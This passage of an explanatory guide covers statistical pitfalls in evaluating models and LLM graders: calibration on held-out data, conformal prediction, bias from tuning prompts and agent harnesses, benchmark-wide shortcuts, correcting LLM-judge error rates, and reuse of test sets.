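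The model's training data are also a poor choice for fitting the curve. A flexible model predicts its own training cases unrealistically well, so those predictions lack most of the error that the curve should remove. *Data Usage with Postprocessing*, an online article about splitting data for machine learning, recommends fitting the correction on a separate set of cases. With 100 cases, 60 might train the model, 20 fit the correction and 20 test the result. If the developer also needs data for comparing versions, the article suggests 50 cases for training, 15 for comparison, 15 for the correction and 20 for testing. In cross-validation, the developer splits each fold's training part again, using three quarters for the model and one quarter for the correction, and scores both on the fold left out.

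Cross-validated predictions for the training cases can also be used for calibration, since each comes from a model that was not trained on that case. In the article's example, a deliberately poor model predicts a time in minutes. A line fitted to cross-validated predictions had an intercept of −38.7 and a slope of 2.48, and applying it to about 2,000 validation cases reduced the typical error from 4.71 to 2.68 minutes. A line fitted directly to those validation cases had an intercept of −39.2 and a slope of 2.49. The choice of data made little difference because there were thousands of cases and only two numbers to fit.

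Reusing training data for calibration can produce less bias than using a very small separate set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, compared histogram binning on a neural network's own training images with binning on 100 separate images. On handwritten digits, with 4,000 training images, reuse reduced the measured bias from 0.85 to 0.58 percentage points. On photographs, with 20,000 training images, it raised the bias from 1.39 to 1.97 points. When they trained the networks with a method that adds random noise, which limits memorization, reuse did better on both datasets. They also derived an upper limit on the bias, which grows with the amount of information the predictions carry about which cases were in the training data. The limit was 8.65 points for the photographs, too loose to show whether reuse will help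 in a given case. A separate set of 1,000 images might also have done better than reuse in every comparison.

### Calibration error on clean data

The integrated calibration index is a common summary of miscalibration. An analyst draws a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk, takes the absolute difference between each patient's predicted risk and the curve's value at that risk, and averages the differences. Machine-learning researchers use a similar measure, the expected calibration error, usually with bins instead of a smooth curve.

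On average, this index is too high even when the validation patients are entirely new. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the cause "folding". The estimated curve varies above and below the true one. Because the index ignores the sign of the error, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. In one of their examples, the true error at a certain risk is 1 percentage point, but the absolute value of the estimate averages 2.5 points. Where the model is perfectly calibrated, the absolute value still averages 0.8 standard errors, which shrinks only as the sample grows.

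They showed this with 40,830 heart-attack patients from a large trial, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They built one model on 8,830 patients and another on 500, measured the index on new patients, and repeated the process 100 times. The table gives the average index in percentage points, before and after the correction that removed the most bias.

| New patients | Model built on 8,830: uncorrected | Model built on 8,830: corrected | Model built on 500: uncorrected | Model built on 500: corrected |
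|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The same good model appears three times as badly calibrated on 500 patients as on 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 1.20 on 500 patients, so a score of 1.30 is little evidence of miscalibration. Before calling a model miscalibrated, an evaluator can compute this baseline by simulating outcomes from the model's predicted probabilities and measuring the index on them.

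The correction in the table shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, chosen so that the result plus the expected folding reproduces the observed average. It lowers the bias but does not always make a single estimate more accurate. In simulations with miscalibrated models, it removed 72% of the average bias for one smoothing method but reduced the average size of the error by only 2%. For another smoothing method, it increased the average size of the error by 10%.

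Folding matters most in comparisons between groups. If a model is equally well calibrated for two ethnic groups, the smaller group will tend to have a higher index, and an auditor may mistake this effect of sample size for unfairness. Sadatsafavi and colleagues mention a published comparison in which the largest group was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

Binning can cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a bin covers stated risks from 0% to 20%. Half its patients have a stated risk of 5% and half 15%, but the true risk is 10% for all of them. The average prediction matches the average outcome, so the bin shows no error, although every prediction is 5 points off. Futami and Fujisawa prove that the binned figure can be above or below the true calibration error on average. Narrower bins hide less of the error but contain fewer cases, which makes folding worse. To balance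 the two effects, they suggest making the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of test cases, or about 10 bins for 1,000 cases.

Fitting a correction curve on the test data and then reporting the calibration error on the same data combines several biases. Reusing the data pushes the reported error towards zero, taking the absolute value of each bin's error raises it, and wide bins may lower it. A plausible result doesn't show that these biases cancelled out.

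### Prediction sets and their guarantee

A model can also indicate uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, called the coverage.

Suppose that the grader states a probability for "right" and for "wrong", and that the developer has 99 labelled answers that played no part in building it. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

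1. Give each labelled answer a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the grader gave to the correct label, so that a high score means a bad mistake.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n answers and coverage 1 − α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new answer, compute the score that each label would have if it were correct, and keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

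If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A new answer with 80% for "right" and 20% for "wrong" gets the set {right}. An answer with 60% for "right" and 40% for "wrong" gets both labels, and the developer can pass it to a human marker.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new answer from the same population as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. This requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds whether the grader is good or bad, though a bad grader produces larger sets. Coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so here it is between 90% and 91%.

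Split conformal prediction reuses data in a small way, because the 99 answers that set the threshold also belong to the population for which the developer promises coverage. The prediction sets cover 90 of those 99 answers (90.9%) and an expected 90% of new answers. The guarantee already allows for this 0.9-point optimism. The exact correction is possible because the developer fixed the threshold's rank before looking at the scores. The cut-off with the highest Youden index has no such correction, because its rank depends on the data.

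The 90% coverage is an average over all the samples of 99 answers that the developer might have drawn. The coverage of any one threshold varies around that average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *Investigating Data Usage for Inductive Conformal Predictors* (Bellotti and Fang, 2024) reports this variation in experiments on predicting the main tree species in small areas of forest. Coverage was correct on average for every split without overlap, but it became unstable when fewer than about 2,000 of the 13,900 examples were left for setting the threshold.

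### Sharing data for tuning and for the threshold

Developers often tune the scores before setting the threshold, usually to make the prediction sets smaller. The counting argument then holds only if each step uses different data. If developers use the same cases for both, the tuning fits those cases in particular, and a new case's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs.

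In *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this overlap on image classifiers. They computed how far coverage was from the 90% target when the same images were used for both steps, then subtracted the distance when separate images were used. They call the difference tuning bias. In the table, temperature scaling adjusts the classifier's confidence with one number for all classes, and vector scaling uses two numbers per class. The examples per number are the number of examples divided by how many of these numbers the method uses.

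| Tuning method and dataset | Numbers fitted | Examples | Examples per number | Tuning bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, 1,000 classes | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.04 |
| Temperature scaling, 100 classes | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.14 |
| Vector scaling, 100 classes | 200 | 2,500 | 12.5 | 1.13 |
| Vector scaling, 1,000 classes | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 6.63 |

In further tests of vector scaling with 1,000 classes, the bias roughly halved when the sample grew from 6,000 to 10,000. Tuning all of the parameters instead of 60% of them raised the bias by more than half.

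The bias depends on more than the number of parameters. When Zeng and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on the shared images, the bias was 21.3 points with 1,000 classes. If all of that is a shortfall in coverage, a set advertised at 90% contains the right label only about 69% of the time. When they allowed only changes that kept the true label's place in the classifier's ranking, the bias fell to 0.02 points. They also prove that temperature scaling has no tuning bias when there are only two labels, as in the grader's case, because changing the temperature leaves the scores in the same order, so the same labels pass the threshold.

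They also give formulas for the largest possible bias. For a choice among M candidates with n examples, the limit is √(ln(2M)/2n) + 1/√(2n ln(2M)). For the grader, with 20 settings and 200 answers, the limit is 12 percentage points, far above any bias they measured for simple tuning. They acknowledge that the formulas are loose, so a developer can use them to see how the bias scales but not to predict its size.

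Reusing training data to set the threshold is riskier than reusing tuning data, because training fits far more numbers than tuning does. Bellotti and Fang divided 2,000 examples equally between training and threshold setting, except for a shared part used for both, which they varied from none to all 2,000. They tested a neural network with about 7,300 weights, with 200 repetitions. As the overlap grew, the prediction sets became smaller. This was partly a real improvement, because the network had more training data, but coverage fell below the stated level with as few as 250 shared examples. The network gives high probabilities to the correct labels of cases it was trained on, so using those cases to set the threshold makes it too strict for new cases.

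At a stated coverage of 99%, they detected the shortfall only with more than 750 shared examples, and they suggest the method may be more robust at high confidence levels. That holds for the shortfall in percentage points, but a one-point shortfall doubles the number of misses at 99% coverage and adds only a tenth at 90%. In another experiment, they kept the overlap at 250 shared examples and made both sets larger. The bias was then mostly undetectable, but such a small overlap also brought almost no benefit.

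### When the same data can serve twice

These results suggest, as a rough rule, that using the same data to fit and evaluate an adjustment is tolerable if the adjustment has one or two fitted parameters, the smaller class has at least a few hundred examples, and an error of one or two points would not change any decision. Adjustments that preserve the ranking of the cases are safer than those that can change it. A flexible model's training data should not be used to set its thresholds or correct its probabilities unless the predictions come from cross-validation.

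A correction curve looks perfect on the cases used to fit it, whether there are 20 or 20,000, so checking it on those cases gives no evidence that it works, even when the rule is met. Any confidence in the curve has to come from the size of the sample and the simplicity of the curve.

The grader's developer would fail the rule. Judging from the medical results, if 40 of the 200 answers are wrong, choosing the cut-off that best separates right from wrong answers would make the reported share of wrong answers caught roughly 2 to 5 percentage points too high. But cross-validating the cut-off takes almost no extra work, as with the choice among the 20 settings.

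## Tuning prompts, agent harnesses and automatic judges

The grader can overfit even though its developer never changes the language model's weights, the numbers set during training. A person or a program chooses the instructions, worked examples and code around the model, and usually keeps whatever scores best on a set of labelled examples. The labelled examples then influence the grader much as they would influence a fitted regression.

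Choosing the prompt with the highest score inflates that score even if no prompt contains anything specific to the labelled answers, as with the 20 equally good settings. Prompts can also store information about those answers. A developer who pastes ten marked answers into the prompt as examples, then tests on 200 answers that include them, has given the system the correct marks for those ten. A rule written after one failure, such as "an answer that mentions chlorophyll but not light is wrong", also carries information from the test answers into the prompt, but is harder to notice. It may correct the mark on one of the 200 answers and cause several wrong marks in next year's exam.

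*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) explains this to social scientists who use language models to label texts. In its example, a model rates how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2. On ten conversations, the model's first ratings agreed poorly with the experts', with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.222 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Seven of the ten ratings were too high and none too low, partly because the model also rewarded goals for being measurable and actionable. Revising the prompt eventually raised alpha to 0.894. Much of a gain like this is probably real, because the revision fixed a misunderstanding that would have affected every conversation, but measuring how much is real requires conversations that played no part in the revisions.

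Cross-validation helps less here than with trained models. Fang and colleagues point out that a fixed model is not refitted for each fold, so it gives an answer the same mark whichever fold the answer falls in, unless its output is random. Folds still help in choosing among the 20 settings, but not with wording that the developer wrote after reading all 200 answers.

Fang and colleagues therefore divide the labelled data into three parts. Researchers write and revise prompts freely on 10–20% of it, compare a frozen list of candidates on another 40–60%, and run the winner on the remaining 20–30%. They also advise setting a target level of agreement before starting, based on what the research needs and how well human annotators agree with each other, and using it to decide when to stop revising. If the model's output varies between runs, they suggest running the prompt several times and averaging.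 Averaging reduces the noise in the model's output, but not the variation due to which texts are in the sample.

### How much the winning prompt's score exceeds its true accuracy

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how much reported accuracy was inflated for automatically tuned prompts. They tested 11 open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They used two tuners, a random search and DSPy, a widely used framework for optimizing prompts. Each tuner had four search budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, giving 44 combinations of model and budget for each subject and tuner. The tuners used a small pool of questions to produce a shortlist of prompts. The researchers used a separate pool for the final report.

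The usual way to report is to score every shortlisted prompt on the whole reporting pool and publish the highest score. Zhang and colleagues propose a repeated-split method instead:

1. Freeze the shortlist, so that nobody adds or edits a prompt from here on.
2. Divide the reporting pool at random into two halves.
3. Score every shortlisted prompt on one half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, with higher weights for better prompts.
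4. Score every prompt on the other half, and average these scores using the weights from step 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten random divisions and average the ten results.
6. For the confidence interval, calculate how much each question contributed to the result, both by affecting the weights and by affecting the held-out scores. Then multiply the contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and see how much the total varies.

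The interval accounts for chance variation in which questions are in the pool, but not for variation in the search, since a second run of the tuner might leave a different shortlist.

Zhang and colleagues compared each reporting method with a reference value, computed by applying the same weighting rule to 100,000 random splits of the stored scores. The score of a winner picked and scored on the same data exceeded the reference by 3.06 points in maths and 1.90 in law with random search, and by 1.43 and 1.01 points respectively with DSPy.

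These figures overstate the winner's curse, because the reference uses a different selection rule. It weights each prompt in proportion to e raised to the power of its accuracy. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only 1.11 times the weight of one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average accuracy of the whole shortlist, and the best prompt on a shortlist should beat that average even on fresh questions. The results at different budgets support this explanation. In maths with random search, the excess fell from 5.19 points at the smallest budget to 2.09 at the largest, whereas selection bias normally grows as the search gets longer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in rules and compare each method with its own target in an appendix.

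Their main results make it possible to roughly separate the two effects. One of their comparison methods also picks the single best prompt, but it picks on half of the questions in the pool, scores the prompt on the other half, and averages over ten splits.

| Subject and tuner | Same-data winner minus reference (points) | Winner scored on the other half minus reference (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
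| Maths, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Maths, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The last column is the better estimate of what reusing the data added, and it is under one point in every row. It is still slightly too high, because choosing the best prompt is less reliable with half the pool than with all of it. The effect may be so small because earlier tuning had already removed weak candidates and left prompts that make mostly the same mistakes.

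A difference of one percentage point can still change a decision. For the model Yi-1.5 in maths, tuned by DSPy with 1.5 million tokens, the default prompt scored 19.6%, the winning prompt scored 21.4% on the data used to select it, and the reference estimate was 19.3%. Judged by the reference, tuning had lowered accuracy. But the winning prompt scored 21.1% on the other half of the data, so most of the gap between its original score and the reference comes from the weighting rule. A developer who will deploy one prompt needs the accuracy of that prompt. Weighting helps when candidates are nearly tied, because the winner then changes from split to split. In simulations of near ties, 95% intervals covered the true value only 89.8% of the time when a single winner was chosen, against 93.7% to 96.0% with weighting.

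### Tuning the whole harness

A program that rewrites an agent's harness has far more freedom than one that chooses among prompts, because it can add tools, memory and code. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that in published tests of such programs, researchers used the same tasks to improve the harness and to report the result, and did not check whether the original agent would have done as well with the same number of extra attempts.

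The team tested both points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, with unit tests that check whether it succeeded. They used three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini), gave every method five rounds, and averaged two runs. In one condition, the agents had no access to the unit tests. In the other, the methods used the tests to guide revisions and select successful attempts. The table gives averages over the three models.

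| Method | Without tests: success rate (%) | With tests: success rate (%) | With tests: solved at least once in five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Repeated revision of one attempt | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved over all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| A separate harness evolved for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

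Giving the unmodified agent five attempts at each task, and counting a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests, raised its success rate from 67.6% to 82.0%. The evolved harness solved 79.0% of tasks at least once. Comparing that figure with the 67.6% baseline would show a gain of 11 points, but the harness's success rate rose by only 2.1 points. That gain is hard to distinguish from noise, because the unchanged initial harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one condition and 56.9% in the other.

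Wang and colleagues then separated the tasks, using 45 to evolve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. The initial and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2% on the held-out tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt in 68. Wang and colleagues conclude that the procedure overfits severely, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks, since the gain on the tuning tasks had been small too. With 34 test tasks, a true gain of several points could also go unnoticed, and with only ten validation tasks, the choice among similar harnesses is nearly random. The experiment does show that this procedure, at this budget, produced no measurable improvement on new tasks.

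The same team found clear gains from letting an agent adapt its harness to a long game while playing it. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover the rules, the score measures how efficiently the agent acts compared with a human. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 with one it could rewrite, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller (48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4), and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse in two of the five. Reusing the feedback is legitimate here because an agent would get the same feedback from the game in real use. The scores measure how well the agent adapts to a game, but not whether the harness written for one game would help in another.

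A larger experiment shows that tuned harnesses can improve results on new tasks of the same kind. In *HarnessFlow*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of six benchmarks once into about 100 validation tasks and about 200 test tasks. Their program made 15 attempts to improve the harness, ran every candidate five times on the validation tasks, and kept the best, which the team then ran on the test tasks. Average test scores rose from 58.59% with the initial harness to 69.48%, a gain of 10.89 points. The gain was 21.7 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 4.2 on a set of hard programming problems.

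The winners' validation scores averaged 74.2%, 4.7 points above their test scores. Part of that gap is probably selection bias, although the two sets contain different tasks and may differ in difficulty. A team that had published the validation score would have overstated a real improvement by almost half.

Several differences may explain why Hong and colleagues found a gain and the Terminal-Bench experiment did not. Hong and colleagues had ten times as many validation tasks and three times as many candidates. Tasks in a benchmark like WebShop share one environment, so a fix for one task often helps with others, whereas terminal tasks range from cryptography to computer graphics. Terminal-Bench may also leave little room for improvement, because an agent with one command-line tool and a short prompt already solves most of the tasks that current models can solve.

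### When a prompt stores lessons about particular tasks

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) gave three programs 200 trial runs each to tune the same agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then added 10 new hard tasks and tested the tuned agents on all 22, running every task twice.

One of the programs, GEPA, rewrites prompts after analyzing failures. The agent it tuned improved from 62.5% to 70.8% on the 12 tuning tasks, but on all 22 tasks it scored 54.5%, below the untuned agent's 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly named lessons about individual tasks. After a second round of tuning on all 22 tasks, the prompt had 195 lines.

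These percentages come from very few runs. On the tuning tasks, GEPA raised the number of successes from 15 to 17 in 24 runs. On the new tasks alone, the figures imply that successes fell from 10 to 7 in 20 runs. A difference of three could easily be chance, so the best evidence of overfitting in this study is the text of the prompt.

The team's "transfer" score combines 12 tasks used for tuning with 10 new ones, which affects the ranking. RELAI-VCL, made by the researchers' own company, scored highest on the 22 tasks, with 72.7% against 68.2% for a rival called Meta Harness. On the 10 new tasks alone, RELAI-VCL succeeded in 65% of runs, compared with 70% for Meta Harness (calculated from the published rates). In the second round, the programs tuned on all 22 tasks and the team tested them on the same 22, so those scores are apparent performance.

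Software can prevent some of this. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which a coding agent improves another agent under restrictions. As in AutoSaddler, the coding agent cannot open the test data or change the scoring code. It has to request every evaluation through a tool that counts requests and refuses them once the budget runs out, which in the main study was after eight. The environment automatically saves each version of the code with its scores, so the number of candidates is known, unlike when many teams tune against one public leaderboard. A cap of eight also limits how much choosing the best candidate inflates the reported score. If eight candidates all had a true accuracy of 80% and were scored independently on 100 tasks, the highest score would be on average 5.7 points too high.

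### Shortcuts that survive held-out tasks

Holding out tasks protects against rules that fit only particular tasks, but not against a rule that exploits a quirk of the whole benchmark, because the held-out tasks share the quirk. Suppose students typed all 200 answers into a form that cut them off at 300 characters. Long answers are more often right, so a tuner might add the rule that an answer ending mid-sentence is probably correct. The rule would also raise the score on held-out answers, but would stop working as soon as the school changed the form.

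Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, call this a benchmark-wide shortcut. A task-specific shortcut, by contrast, might be recognizing a question's identifier and opening the document known to hold its answer. They found a candidate for a benchmark-wide shortcut in OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, 95.2% of the statements of units, such as "in millions of dollars", come directly before a table. A harness that always looks for units there would do well across the collection for a reason unrelated to understanding tables.

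Their method, CHASE, uses two programs. One improves the harness, and the other tries to remove that improvement by changing how the benchmark is presented, such as the order of fields in search results, without changing any question or answer. If the loss also appears on fresh tasks, every later harness must also keep its gains on the changed version.

The clearest test used artificial accounting tasks with shortcuts that the team had planted so that it could also remove them. The team scored the final harnesses on 208 tasks not used during tuning.

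| Harness | Accuracy on the benchmark as released (%) | Accuracy with the shortcuts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| HarnessEvolve, a tuner that checks its changes on held-out tasks | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

HarnessEvolve's gain over the initial harness fell from 11.7 points to 3.0, so about three quarters of an improvement that had passed a held-out test depended on the shortcuts. The initial harness's score also fell sharply, so most of that score depended on the planted shortcuts before any tuning. Ordinary benchmarks probably depend less on shortcuts.

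On real programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output. HarnessEvolve's gain over the initial harness fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, and CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48. These figures come from 21 tasks with five attempts each, so HarnessEvolve's drop is a net change of five attempts in 105. The comparison also favours CHASE, because its tuning required gains to hold under the same change.

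An easier check is to test on material from another source. On 76 held-out OfficeQA questions, the scores were nearly equal: 68.0% for the initial harness, 69.3% for HarnessEvolve and 68.9% for CHASE. On 90 questions about a different set of documents, the initial harness scored 27.0%, HarnessEvolve 24.1% and CHASE 30.4%. The grader's developer could do the same with a few dozen answers from another school's exam.

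### Correcting a judge's errors

Using the grader as an automatic judge adds another accuracy figure, that of the system it judges. Suppose the grader marks an AI system's answers to 1,000 questions. The system's developer wants to publish the share of answers that are truly right but has only the share that the grader marked as right, and the grader's errors make the two differ.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978. Sensitivity here is the share of truly right answers that the judge marks as right, and specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks as wrong. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge marks as right

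p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If half of the system's answers are right, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% is 80% accurate, like the grader in the running example. It marks 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the answers as right. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 50%, which is the true share of right answers.

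With this judge, the raw share is too high if fewer than 75% of the system's answers are right and too low if more are. The judge also shrinks every difference between systems to 60% of its true size. If a new version raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90%, the raw share rises only from 60% to 84%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human labels and the formula divides their errors by 0.6. If people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers and the judge marks 1,000 answers, the interval around the corrected 50% is about ±10 points. Having the judge mark a million answers would narrow it only to about ±9. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the system, without a judge, the interval would be about ±7.

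Lee and colleagues calculate when the judge is still worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and its marks cost nothing, both have to exceed about 85% when half of the answers are right, and about 89% when 80% are right. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better, although the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Someone with a fixed labelling budget can also narrow the interval by first labelling about ten of each kind of answer as a pilot, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

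### Why the judge needs its own labels

The human labels used for the correction should be separate from those used to write the judge's prompt. Otherwise the measured sensitivity and specificity are apparent performance and tend to be too high. Suppose they come out as 95% and 80% when the true values are 90% and 70%. The judge still marks 60% of the answers as right, but the correction now gives (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 53.3%, instead of the true 50%, so it removes only two thirds of the error. The interval does not account for the remaining error, because its formula assumes that the labels had no influence on the judge. Marking more answers does not help either, and the same inflated sensitivity and specificity distort the score of every system that the judge evaluates.

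Separate labels are necessary but may not be enough. The correction remains valid if the labelled answers contain a different share of right answers from the system under test, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. This assumption can fail. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that judges deciding whether a source document supports a claim tended to accept unsupported claims that copied the document's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it, so these judges' error rates depend on a system's writing style.

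Godbole and Jia tested whether adjustments made to a judge for one AI system also work for others. They used texts that six systems had written for four kinds of task, with human labels for every claim. They adjusted one judge with the labels for one system, estimated the share of unsupported claims for the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. They tuned the judge's threshold either to make its share of unsupported claims equal to the human share or to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. They also tried the correction formula with an unchanged threshold. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points.

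| Texts | No adjustment | Threshold tuned to match the human share | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Matching the human share reduced the error in all four rows. Tuning for balanced accuracy increased it in all four, although a public ranking of these judges uses that measure. A judge can get better at telling good claims from bad while its count of good claims gets less accurate, because the count is correct whenever it wrongly accepts as many claims as it wrongly rejects. For the same reason, a threshold that matches the human share for one system should fail to match it for another that makes errors much more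 or much less often.

The correction made the estimates worse in three of the four rows. It did worst with labels from GPT-3.5-turbo, the most accurate system, whose texts contained few unsupported claims for estimating one of the judge's two error rates. With those labels, the average error on the CNN/DM summaries was 65.6 points. Lee and colleagues got much better results on Chatbot Arena, where the correction reduced the bias for all six models tested and the 95% intervals covered the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But they drew their labels at random from the comparisons they were evaluating, and they kept the judge's error rates fixed when they simulated differing datasets. The studies support using the correction with labels that come from the system under test and include plenty of both right and wrong answers. They give little support for using error rates measured on another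 system.

### A data plan for the grader

Suppose again that the 200 labelled answers come from 40 students who each answered the same five questions, and that the grader will mark next year's students on those questions. The shares recommended by Fang and colleagues would leave only 40 to 60 answers for the final test. With so few answers in total, the developer can shift the balance towards the figure that will be published:

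1. **Assign students at random to three groups of 5, 15 and 20, before anyone reads an answer.** This gives 25, 75 and 100 answers. A colleague keeps the labels of the last 100.
2. **Write prompts using only the 25 answers.** The developer can read them, study the grader's mistakes and revise as often as necessary. Any worked examples in the prompt come from this group. If a program writes the prompts, it gets access to these 25 answers and no others.
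3. **Freeze the 20 settings and score them all on the 75 answers.** The developer picks the highest score and changes nothing afterwards. In the earlier example of an 85% setting and an 80% one, 75 unrelated answers would identify the better one about 86% of the time, against 90% for 100 answers.
4. **Run the chosen setting once on the last 100 answers.** The developer reports its accuracy, its sensitivity and its specificity, with an interval for each that allows for five answers per student. If the model's output is random, each answer gets several runs and the plan states how to combine them.
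5. **Try the finished grader on a few dozen answers from another exam.** A large drop may mean that the prompt relies on some habit of the original collection. The developer reports this figure separately, because it describes a different population.

If the grader will also judge an AI system, the developer should not estimate the grader's error rates from the student answers. If 20 of the last 100 student answers are wrong and the grader catches 14 of them, the Wilson interval for its specificity runs from 48% to 85%, and the AI system's wrong answers may not resemble the students'. The developer should have people label about 200 randomly chosen answers from the AI system and keep those labels out of further work on the prompt. If the grader's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%, the share of those 200 answers that people labelled right is the better figure to publish, and the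 grader's marks are more useful for quick comparisons during development. Correcting the marks for the grader's error rates becomes worthwhile once its sensitivity and specificity are both near 90% on the labelled answers.

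## Using one test set many times

The plan for the grader ends with one run on 100 held-back answers. If the developer keeps revising the grader and rerunning it on those answers, the answers gradually become calibration data, even if the colleague who keeps the labels never shows them to anyone.

The same thing can happen to a whole research field. A benchmark is a public test set on which many teams compare their systems. Each team may test only a few systems, but the teams copy what scored well in each other's papers and drop what did not, so the field as a whole tunes its systems to the benchmark.

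### Fixed lists and adaptive choice

The winner's excess grows very slowly with the number of candidates if they all exist before anyone sees a score, as the 20 frozen settings did. The excess can grow much faster when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, a practice statisticians call adaptive choice.

Suppose a developer submits 100 graders that each mark answers at random, so that each has a true accuracy of 50%. On 100 test answers, their scores vary around 50% with a standard error of 5 points, and the best of them scores about 62.5%. The developer can get a higher score by combining all 100 graders. If a grader scores 46%, reversing all its marks gives a grader that scores 54%. After the developer reverses every grader that scored below 50%, the 100 graders average about 54% on the test answers. The developer then submits one more grader, which marks each answer by a majority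 vote of the 100. Because the 100 graders are, on average, slightly better than chance on the test answers, the vote scores about 79% on them, but it is still right only half the time on new answers.

| Random graders submitted | Best single score on 100 answers (%) | Score of the majority vote (%) | True accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 50 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 78.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 99.4 | 50 |

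*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rates. For k candidates and n test cases, the error in measured accuracy is of order √(log k / n) if the candidates are fixed in advance, and can reach √(k/n) if they are chosen adaptively, using earlier test results. The paper notes that the adaptive strategy resembles the common practice of combining the models that score well. A larger test set reduces the error in both cases. With 10,000 test answers, the majority vote of 100 random graders would score only about 53%.

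The difference also follows from counting the versions a developer might have tested. A score on 100 answers can take 101 values, and each value could lead to a different next version. The tenth version could therefore be any of up to 101⁹ (about 10¹⁸) versions, though the developer builds only ten. An error bound that holds for whichever version the developer builds has to cover all of them. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. For k tested versions, that logarithm grows in proportion to k if each version depends on earlier scores, but only as log k if the list is fixed in advance.

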